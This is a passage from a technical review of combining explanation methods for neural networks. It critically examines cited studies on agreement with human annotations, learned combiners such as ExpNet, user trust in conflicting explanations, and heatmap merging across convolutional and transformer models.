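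## Comparisons with human annotations

Several groups evaluate their combined explanations by measuring how well the merged scores match an outline that a person drew around an object or the words that an annotator marked. This tests whether an explanation is plausible to people, whereas replacing values inside the model tests whether it is faithful to the model.

### Object outlines

Hogea and colleagues merged four kinds of heatmap from a standard image transformer: attention rollout, LRP, Grad-CAM and a saliency map (the absolute gradient at each pixel). They tried every pair and every set of three on photographs from Pascal VOC, in which people have outlined the objects.

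The model was pretrained on a different dataset, so the researchers kept only photographs where it gave the main class a probability above 85%, to make sure it had found the relevant parts. They used Otsu's automatic threshold to turn each heatmap into an outline, then compared it with the human outline by the Jaccard index (shared area over combined area), given here as a percentage. The merged maps are geometric means.

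| Combination | Jaccard index | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|
| LRP and rollout | 48.36 | 46.51 (rollout) |
| LRP and saliency | 35.18 | 36.41 (LRP) |
| Rollout and saliency | 27.60 | 46.51 (rollout) |
| LRP and Grad-CAM | 22.31 | 36.41 (LRP) |
| Rollout and Grad-CAM | 22.30 | 46.51 (rollout) |
| Saliency and Grad-CAM | 16.40 | 12.43 (Grad-CAM) |
| LRP, saliency and rollout | 38.93 | 46.51 (rollout) |
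| LRP, rollout and Grad-CAM | 32.96 | 46.51 (rollout) |
| LRP, saliency and Grad-CAM | 25.97 | 36.41 (LRP) |
| Saliency, rollout and Grad-CAM | 21.84 | 46.51 (rollout) |

Two of the ten combinations did better than the best single method in them, and one of those two combines the weakest methods. No combination of three methods came close to rollout alone. The best pair beat rollout by 1.85 points, but Hogea and colleagues give neither the number of photographs nor a margin of error, so this lead could easily be noise.

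The 85% filter also narrows the result by removing photographs on which the model was unsure, which are often the ones users want explained. Photographs that a model classifies confidently probably also tend to show one large, clear object, which suits a broad map like rollout's.

The reported advantage of the geometric mean over the product must come from the cut-off, since the two rules rank all pixels identically. For example, if four patches have products of 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 1, Otsu's method puts the cut-off above 0.36, so the outline contains one patch. The geometric means are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the cut-off falls below 0.6, so the outline contains two. If the object covers the two highest patches, the Jaccard index rises from 50 to 100.

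The cut-off even determines whether merging seems to help. On the skin-lesion photographs, LRP alone scored 50.5. No pair merged by the product beat that, but two pairs merged by the geometric mean did, LRP with rollout (62.1) and LRP with saliency (55.0). The square root of LRP's own map would be a fair control, since it would probably have a larger outline too, but Hogea and colleagues didn't try it. Their skin-lesion tables also need checking, because they give Grad-CAM a Jaccard index of 23.4 and an F1 score of 19.8. The F1 score of an outline equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index as a fraction, so it can't be lower than $J$.

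They also offer a proof that the geometric mean makes a map more explainable. It uses the pigeonhole principle to show that some pairs of pixels must share a value, because there are more pairs than possible values of the mean. This also holds for two maps of random noise with values rounded to 256 levels, so it doesn't support their claim about explainability.

Even a large, carefully measured gain on this test would be weak evidence of faithfulness. If a model recognises a bird by its head, and the head fills a fifth of the outline, a perfectly faithful map would get a Jaccard index of about 20. A separate network trained to segment birds would score far higher without any access to the model being explained.

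### Evidence in medical records

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) explained a transformer that reads a hospital discharge summary and assigns codes for diagnoses and procedures. They noticed that attention and gradient methods often gave unreliable explanations but rarely failed in the same places, so the two might complement each other.

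Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies attention by input times gradient:

$$s_i = A_{ji}\,\left\lVert X_i \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial X_i}\right\rVert_2$$

$X_i$ is the input vector of token $i$ and $f_j$ is the output for code $j$. The double bars denote vector length, so the score has no sign and can't show evidence against a code. $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight on token $i$ for code $j$ in the model's final layer. Every code has its own query in that layer, so this model's attention already depends on the class, unlike ordinary attention.

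The researchers compared the scores with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for each code. The test set has only 61 summaries, though each has about 14 codes. The marks are also incomplete. If a summary mentions hypertension several times, the annotators may have marked only the first mention, and a method that highlights a later mention loses points.

The table gives averages over ten trained copies of the standard model. Comprehensiveness here is the average share of the original probability lost as the tester masks up to 100 of the top tokens, and sufficiency is the average share lost when only up to 100 of the top tokens remain.

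| Explanation | F1 against marked passages (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Attention times its own gradient | 34.8 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
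| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

AttInGrad matched the annotators best, though its faithfulness is less clear. It beat attention on both removal measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but input times gradient had better sufficiency in all five trained copies of the model. AttInGrad's lead over attention on comprehensiveness was 0.04, about as large as its own variation between copies. It is therefore a good compromise between attention and input times gradient, but it beats the best single method only on comprehensiveness.

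Multiplying attention by its own gradient, as Grad-SAM does, didn't help in the coding model. In the breast MRI study, most of the gradient's benefit seemed to come from information about the class. The coding model's attention weights already contain that information, which may be why their gradient added nothing.

Edin and colleagues attributed much of attention's weakness to tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation. These made up 32% of all tokens but only 6% of those in the passages annotators marked, and attention often ranked them near the top. The more of them a copy of the model had among its top five tokens, the lower its attention explanations scored on both comprehensiveness and agreement with the annotators. Earlier layers probably store information from neighbouring words in these tokens, much as image transformers use register tokens, and the final layer then attends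 to them. Input times gradient traces the prediction back to the original tokens, so it gives punctuation a lower score.

To test this account, Edin and colleagues set the scores of all such tokens to zero. Attention's F1 score rose from 36.5 to 40.2, and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4, which cut AttInGrad's lead by more than half, to 2.2 points. They conclude that something beyond filtering must contribute, but the remaining lead is smaller than the variation between trained copies. The product also can't fully repair the fault. It lowers the score of a comma that holds information about "hypertension", but the score of "hypertension" itself stays low because its attention weight is low.

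Another way to repair attention is to train it on the annotations. Edin and colleagues trained a version of the model whose attention had to match the marked passages. Its attention reached an F1 score of 42.2, and AttInGrad added less than one point. The model's gradient explanations barely improved, with input times gradient rising from 31.6 to 32.0. They should have improved more if the model had learned to use better evidence, so the researchers suspect that the extra training mostly corrected the attention scores and left the model's reasoning unchanged.

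They also tested masking methods, but on only one trained copy of the model, because LIME and KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes per summary. On that copy, LIME reached an F1 score of 36.1, compared with 39.9 for AttInGrad and 38.3 for attention.

### Learning the combination from marked words

Hogea and Edin chose their formulas by hand. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a small network, ExpNet, to find the formula from examples of words that people consider important. ExpNet explains BERT classifiers. For each token, it receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention from the classification token to that token in each of the 12 heads, and the attention in the opposite direction. One hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a probability that the token is important. ExpNet has 417 parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT.

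Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The tasks were detecting sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). The 12 other methods in the comparison marked a fixed number of top tokens in every text, while ExpNet marked every token with a probability above 0.5. The last two columns, calculated from the reported precision and recall, show how many words each method marked for every word the annotators marked.

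| Task left out of training | ExpNet F1 | Best other F1 | ExpNet: words marked per annotated word | Best other: words marked per annotated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.398 | 0.350 (TransMM) | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 0.468 | 0.356 (Grad-CAM) | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| HateXplain | 0.473 | 0.396 (Grad-CAM) | 1.0 | 0.6 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three tasks, but the fixed cut-offs hurt the other methods. On CoLA they marked 15 tokens per sentence, and several of them reached a recall of 100% simply because they marked every word. Their F1 scores there say almost nothing about how well they rank words. A random baseline scored 0.387 on CoLA, above all 12 methods. (The random scores for CoLA and HateXplain look swapped. If so, random marking was almost level with the best of the 12 on HateXplain instead.)

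The area under the ROC curve is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. ExpNet scored above 0.7 on each task, so what it learned does transfer. It did best on SST-2, but some gradient methods did slightly better on the other two tasks. Much of its F1 advantage may therefore come from choosing a better number of words.

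Mihaila's tests of individual parts give mixed support for combining signals. Using both directions of attention raised the score on CoLA (0.468 against 0.391 for the better direction), made no difference on SST-2, and did worse than either direction alone on HateXplain. Adding the token's hidden vector, a different kind of signal, lowered the score on all three tasks.

The larger question is what ExpNet learns, because only the HateXplain marks in the training data came from people. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts for the other two tasks, so the version that Mihaila tested on HateXplain had learned from no human marks. Mihaila writes that two people annotated the SST-2 and CoLA test texts independently, but the appendix describes them verifying some of the language model's marks. If so, the training and test marks share a source, and the annotators' high agreement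 (0.84 on SST-2, where 1 is perfect) may partly reflect that. On HateXplain, where three people marked each text, agreement was only 0.46, so there is no single human answer for an explanation to match.

ExpNet could also learn what people expect instead of what the model does. Its inputs come from attention weights that BERT computes before its final classifier, so replacing that classifier with one that gave the opposite answers would not change any ExpNet score. Attention alone has this flaw too, but ExpNet also favours words that look like good reasons.

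The danger is greatest when the model is wrong. Mihaila trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT classified correctly. On a misclassified review, ExpNet might highlight the words that justify the right answer. Edin and colleagues point out that an explanation of a mistake can look plausible only if it ignores how the model reached its answer. In their study, the explanations matched the human annotations much less well for codes that the model missed, as one would hope.

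Mihaila describes ExpNet's output as aligned with annotators' reasoning, not as ground truth, and argues that agreement with people is a sounder test than removal because masked text is unnatural. But agreement with people measures a different property, so it can't replace a removal test. Planted evidence, like Zhou and Shah's, would test ExpNet directly. If a classifier depends on whether the article is "a" or "the", a faithful method has to mark the articles, which no annotator would.

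### How people react to several explanations

Plausibility also affects which explanation people choose to believe. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners conflicting explanations of a defendant's predicted risk score, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and input times gradient in 7%. About a third justified their choice by the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third said that one explanation matched their intuition better. People who choose by intuition will tend to reject an explanation that reveals a model's odd behaviour.

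Merging the explanations would spare users the choice, but it would also hide conflicts that can be useful. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a simple linear classifier. Each person judged 20 reviews, and the classifier was wrong on 8 of them. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of those 8 wrong answers that a person accepted. One group saw only the prediction, and another also saw highlighted words supporting it. A third group saw the same highlights plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting that. The fourth saw words for and against the prediction, all from the first model.

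People who saw the second model's case relied significantly less on wrong predictions than those who saw one explanation. They also relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw both sides from a single model, so extra information alone doesn't explain the effect. Accuracy did not change significantly, so they probably rejected more correct predictions as well.

No group in the experiment saw the second model's prediction without its highlighted words, so the effect may have come mostly from learning that another model disagreed. The experiment also used two disagreeing models, whereas an ensemble of explanations combines several explanations of one model. Two heatmaps of the same prediction could confuse people without helping them judge whether the prediction is wrong. The review *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) cites some earlier studies in which conflicting explanations confused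 users and lowered their trust, and another in which a variety of explanations improved understanding.

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), users shown more explanation for a wrong prediction also tended to be more confident in it. Highlights that match human judgement may not help much either. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) compared highlights made by people with those from integrated gradients and a form of LRP. The human highlights were the best of the three, but participants in the control conditions did just as well.

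## Combining convolutional networks and transformers

Most of the proposals so far merge several explanations of one model. Some researchers combine the models as well, usually a convolutional network and a transformer, and present one heatmap for the combined model. Convolutional layers respond to local texture and edges, while attention layers can relate distant parts of an image, so they again hope each will cover the other's weaknesses.

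A developer can combine convolutional and transformer layers in one network, average the predictions of two separate networks, or keep the networks separate and merge only their heatmaps. Heatmaps from these three approaches may look alike but explain different things.

### One network with both kinds of layer

In a hybrid network, convolutional layers typically run first and turn the image into a coarse grid of vectors. Attention layers then exchange information between the grid cells. The user can get a map from each part, for example Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer and rollout from the attention layers. Both maps explain the same model, so a single removal test can check each map and any merged version.

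Averaging is an odd way to join the two maps, however, because the layers behind them are successive steps of one calculation. Let $R_c$ be the contribution of grid cell $c$ to the class score, and $s_{pc}$ the share of that cell's content that comes from pixel $p$. The pixel's contribution is then

$$R_p = \sum_c s_{pc}\,R_c$$

If two cells contribute 0.8 and 0.2, and a pixel supplies half of the stronger cell and a tenth of the weaker one, the pixel contributes 0.42. Relevance propagation works this way. Grad-CAM and rollout instead enlarge the grid to the size of the image, as if each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it. A cell deep in a convolutional network usually depends on a much larger area.

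Multiplying Grad-CAM by rollout also counts the attention layers twice. The gradient of the class score passes back through them before it reaches the convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM already reflects them.

### Averaged predictions

Let $f_1$ be the class score of a convolutional network and $f_2$ that of a separate transformer. If the system's output is their average, $F = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_1 + f_2)$, the integrated gradients of the pair follow directly, because the derivative and the integral of a sum are the sums of the derivatives and integrals:

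$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{f_1 + f_2}{2}\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{IG}_i(f_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{IG}_i(f_2)$$

Integrated gradients takes the derivative at points $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, and both networks must use the same baseline image $x'$. Averaging their two maps then gives exactly the integrated gradients map for the pair's averaged output $F$, and the map's scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Averaging also gives the pair's map for input times gradient, occlusion and exact Shapley values, since all these methods are linear in the model's output.

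The merged map is not faithful to either network alone. Its distance from the convolutional network's map is half the disagreement between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F) - \mathrm{IG}_i(f_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{IG}_i(f_2) - \mathrm{IG}_i(f_1)\big)$$

Suppose that, in a photograph of a boat, the convolutional network's map gives 0.8 to the water and 0.1 to the boat, while the transformer's gives 0.1 to the water and 0.7 to the boat. The pair's map averages these, giving 0.45 to the water and 0.40 to the boat. This is correct for the pair, but it overstates the boat's importance to the convolutional network by a factor of four, so anyone who later drops the transformer to save computation needs a new map.

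Nearly every merging procedure first rescales the maps, which breaks the equality. If the convolutional network's scores are 0.9 for the water and 0 for the boat, and the transformer's are 0 and 0.1, the pair's correct scores are 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing each map by its sum before averaging gives 0.5 and 0.5, as if the two networks had reacted equally strongly.

Setting negative scores to zero also breaks it. If a region adds 0.3 to one network's score and subtracts 0.3 from the other's, its effect on the pair is zero, so the two maps should cancel there. When the maps explain a single model, such a cancellation can hide a disagreement between methods.

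The maps must also explain the quantity that the system averages. Suppose the networks assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 to a class. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.80, but averaging the raw scores and then converting to a probability gives 0.92. Attributions for the probabilities therefore average correctly only in a system that averages probabilities. Grad-CAM maps don't average correctly in either system, because Grad-CAM clips its weighted sum at zero.

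Scores that measure a model's prediction error don't average this way either, because squared error isn't linear in the output. This is consistent with the earlier comparison by Paillard and colleagues, in which averaging models and averaging their importance scores gave different results.

### Merged maps from separate models

If the developer merges only the heatmaps, the system has no combined output for the merged map to explain. Averaging two integrated gradients maps without rescaling would still describe the pair above, which could be built even though nobody runs it. Averaging a Grad-CAM map for the convolutional network with a rollout map for the transformer doesn't give the attribution of any model, real or hypothetical, though it is a more tempting choice because each method suits its own architecture. Rollout also doesn't depend on the class score.

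A removal test can't show whether such a map is faithful, because the tester has to choose one model to run. In the boat example, half of the map would look wrong whichever network was tested. The map could still be useful for locating objects, but that is a test of plausibility. If each map is faithful to its own network, taking the smaller of the two scores at each point would show which regions both networks rely on.

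### Whether methods carry over between architectures

Merging explanation maps from two architectures requires a method that works on both. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested this on wafer maps, which are 64 by 64 grids marking each chip on a semiconductor wafer as working or faulty. They trained four classifiers to recognise defect patterns and ran the deletion test on 198 wafer maps, replacing pixels with zeros. They repeated the test with blurring instead of zeros, and ran it with zeros on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better.

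| Network | Explanation | Wafers, zeros | Random order, zeros | Wafers, blur | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 | – | – |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
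| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

On the wafer maps, Grad-CAM did no better than random on the standard transformer, while rollout did far better. Jia and colleagues conclude that an explanation is more faithful when it is based on the mechanism the network uses to reach its decision, which for this transformer is attention.

But Grad-CAM was also at chance on the two convolutional networks, the type of model it was designed for, so its failure on the transformer isn't clear evidence that it failed to transfer. The images may be too small. At this size, Swin's last layer has only a 2 by 2 grid, and the standard versions of the convolutional networks shrink images by the same factor. Their heatmaps were mostly blobs filling one corner, in nearly the same place for every wafer.

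The transformer's Grad-CAM score may also be due to the choice of layer. Jia and colleagues applied the method to the last encoder layer, and the example they print is blank. Nishankar and colleagues point out that the final patch vectors of a standard image transformer receive no gradient, because the classifier uses only the classification token. They therefore applied Grad-CAM to the input to the last block, and it got its high pointing game score on that model this way. If Jia and colleagues used the layer's output, their map was zero everywhere and its ranking was arbitrary. Grad-CAM also did clearly better than rollout on a transformer in the breast MRI study.

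The ranking of the networks changed on the product photographs, where rollout scored worst and Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 scored best. It also changed on the wafers when the test used blurring instead of zeros. The study gives random baselines only for the wafer test with zeros, so it is unclear whether rollout's 0.770 is worse than chance or the test is insensitive on that network.

RISE's scores suggest that the test is part of the problem. RISE scored 0.09 to 0.13 on the wafers across all four networks, better than every other method, but 0.66 to 0.94 on the photographs, where Grad-CAM beat it on three networks. The photograph classifiers only had to tell good products from defective ones, and the filler that replaces removed pixels may look like a defect. Confidence that the product was defective would then stay high whichever pixels the tester removed.

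The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues is broader, covering one convolutional network and seven transformer or hybrid designs. For each pair of networks, they compared how the explanation methods ranked on the pointing game. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no correlation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

These figures probably exaggerate the differences somewhat. On MobileViT, a hybrid of convolutional and attention layers, every method scored between 0.88 and 1.00, so the order within that range is partly noise. A stricter measure is the share of a heatmap's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map gets 0.18 on this measure.

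| Explanation | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | MobileViT (hybrid) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

On this measure, the hybrid closely resembled the convolutional network. The clearest failure was Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2. This network replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation and gives every position access to the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found that its final activations varied much less across the image than Swin's (0.29 against 0.56), so Grad-CAM has little information for locating the object.

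These results all concern plausibility. The benchmark's two faithfulness measures showed no significant difference between the methods after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. They regard one result ($p = 0.57$) as a real failure to distinguish the methods and the other ($p = 0.055$ after correction) as inconclusive.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, includes removal tests on larger models. It compares 11 methods on a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a standard image transformer (ViT-Base) and the image half of CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. It averages each method's rank over six measures, on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 and next to last on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM came fourth on ResNet-50 and first on ViT-Base, and occlusion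 came first on CLIP.

The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives the separate ImageNet scores, which show less change. Guided integrated gradients, included in the table below, chooses its path based on gradient size. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Explanation | Insertion: ResNet-50 | Insertion: ViT-Base | Insertion: CLIP | Deletion: ResNet-50 | Deletion: ViT-Base | Deletion: CLIP |
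|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.525 | 0.384 | 0.165 | 0.138 | 0.248 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.406 | 0.360 | 0.083 | 0.142 | 0.067 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.279 | 0.390 | 0.307 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.065 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.257 | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.163 | 0.093 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.173 | 0.086 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

Of the 11 methods, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score on both ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, and guided integrated gradients had the best deletion score on both. Each came a close second on CLIP. The best methods on these two tests therefore carried over from the convolutional network to the transformer, at least on ImageNet. SmoothGrad also ranked third or fourth on ImageNet for both ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, so its drop in the overall table comes from the medical images, for which the study used separately trained weights.

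The average behind the overall ranks also counts one measure twice, because two of the six measures have identical scores in the ImageNet tables. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to their training, reasoning that both divide images into patches 32 pixels wide. But according to the supplement, the ImageNet version of ViT-Base used 16-pixel patches, which gives it four times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

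### Choosing methods for a combination

These results are a reason to choose methods by testing them on the model that the user wants to explain. A ranking from ResNet-50 is a reasonable starting point for a standard image transformer, but a poor one for a network with linear attention. Some methods may not be available for a given model, such as rollout for networks without a classification token.

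Changing the architecture can also remove the variety that an ensemble depends on. In the table above, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient have different scores on ResNet-50 but identical scores on both transformers. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU units, and standard transformers use GELU instead. The two methods therefore produce the same map, and an ensemble that includes both counts it twice.

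Each method should at least beat a random ordering on the model being explained before it enters the ensemble. Fitting the weights to each image, as Decker and colleagues do, can automatically exclude a failed map, but only if the removal test used for fitting can detect the failure.

For two networks whose predictions are averaged, the simplest safe choice is to apply a masking method to the pair as a whole, because this requires no access to either network's internals and no rule for merging maps. Integrated gradients needs far fewer runs than RISE, which uses thousands of masks, but gradient maps on transformers tend to be noisy, and averaging them with a convolutional network's map doesn't remove that noise.

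### A hybrid network for brain tumours

Kaprekar, Gudigar and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-level attention CNN-transformer based framework for the detection of brain tumor*, built a hybrid network that classifies MRI scans as showing one of three types of tumour or none. A convolutional network, EfficientNet-B0, supplies features from a middle layer and its last layer. Small attention modules reweight the channels and positions of each set. A four-block transformer then processes both sets, and the final classifier uses the transformer's output and both sets of convolutional features. The network's average accuracy on 1,311 test scans was 99.3%.

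The heatmap combines two signals, but they are not one from each architecture. One, $S_{\text{grad}}$, is the absolute gradient of the class score at each pixel. The other, $S_{\text{act}}$, is the average activation of the last convolutional features after reweighting. With both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the map is

$$S = S_{\text{grad}}^{\,0.3} \times S_{\text{act}}^{\,0.7}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean that does not include the transformer's attention weights. The transformer affects the map only because the gradient passes back through it.

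The software then keeps the top tenth of the pixels, removes specks and treats the largest connected area as the tumour. A shape score summarises this area, mainly by its size and its share of the heatmap's total, but doesn't test whether the model uses the area.

A perturbation score is meant to measure faithfulness. The tester takes the top 1% of pixels, about 500, and replaces those inside the region with the average colour, then those outside it. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ be one minus the area under the confidence curve during each stage. The score is

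$$T = 0.6\,D_{\text{in}} + 0.4\,\frac{D_{\text{in}}}{D_{\text{in}} + D_{\text{out}}}$$

The fraction should show whether the region matters more than its surroundings, but the order of the stages prevents this. Suppose the confidence falls steadily from 1 to 0 while the tester replaces the pixels inside the region, and then stays at 0. $D_{\text{in}}$ is 0.5 and $D_{\text{out}}$ is 1, so the fraction is 0.33, although the region caused the whole drop. Unless the confidence recovers, the fraction cannot exceed 0.5. The reported averages are 0.35 to 0.37, so the region might matter a great deal or only moderately.

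Kaprekar and colleagues also rescale each confidence curve to run from 0 to 1. If this stretches every curve to the full range, a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 counts as much as a drop from 0.99 to 0.01.

One radiologist judged the highlighted regions on the 906 test scans that showed a tumour and accepted 87.6% of them, from 99% for meningiomas down to 74% for pituitary tumours. This supports the map's plausibility but is little evidence of whether the model depends on those regions.

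The ablation study doesn't isolate the effect of combining the two signals, because it changes the classifier and measures accuracy. Adding a transformer to EfficientNet-B0 lowered accuracy, and the gain came only with the features from the middle layer. The full model reached 99.47% on the data split used for this study, which is 7 errors in 1,311 scans, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about one scan. A proper comparison would be easy, because changing the exponents in the map's formula from 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 and 0 gives the gradient map alone, and 0 and 1 gives the activation map alone. Running the same removal test on all three maps, with a random ordering as a baseline, would show whether the combined map does better than either map alone.
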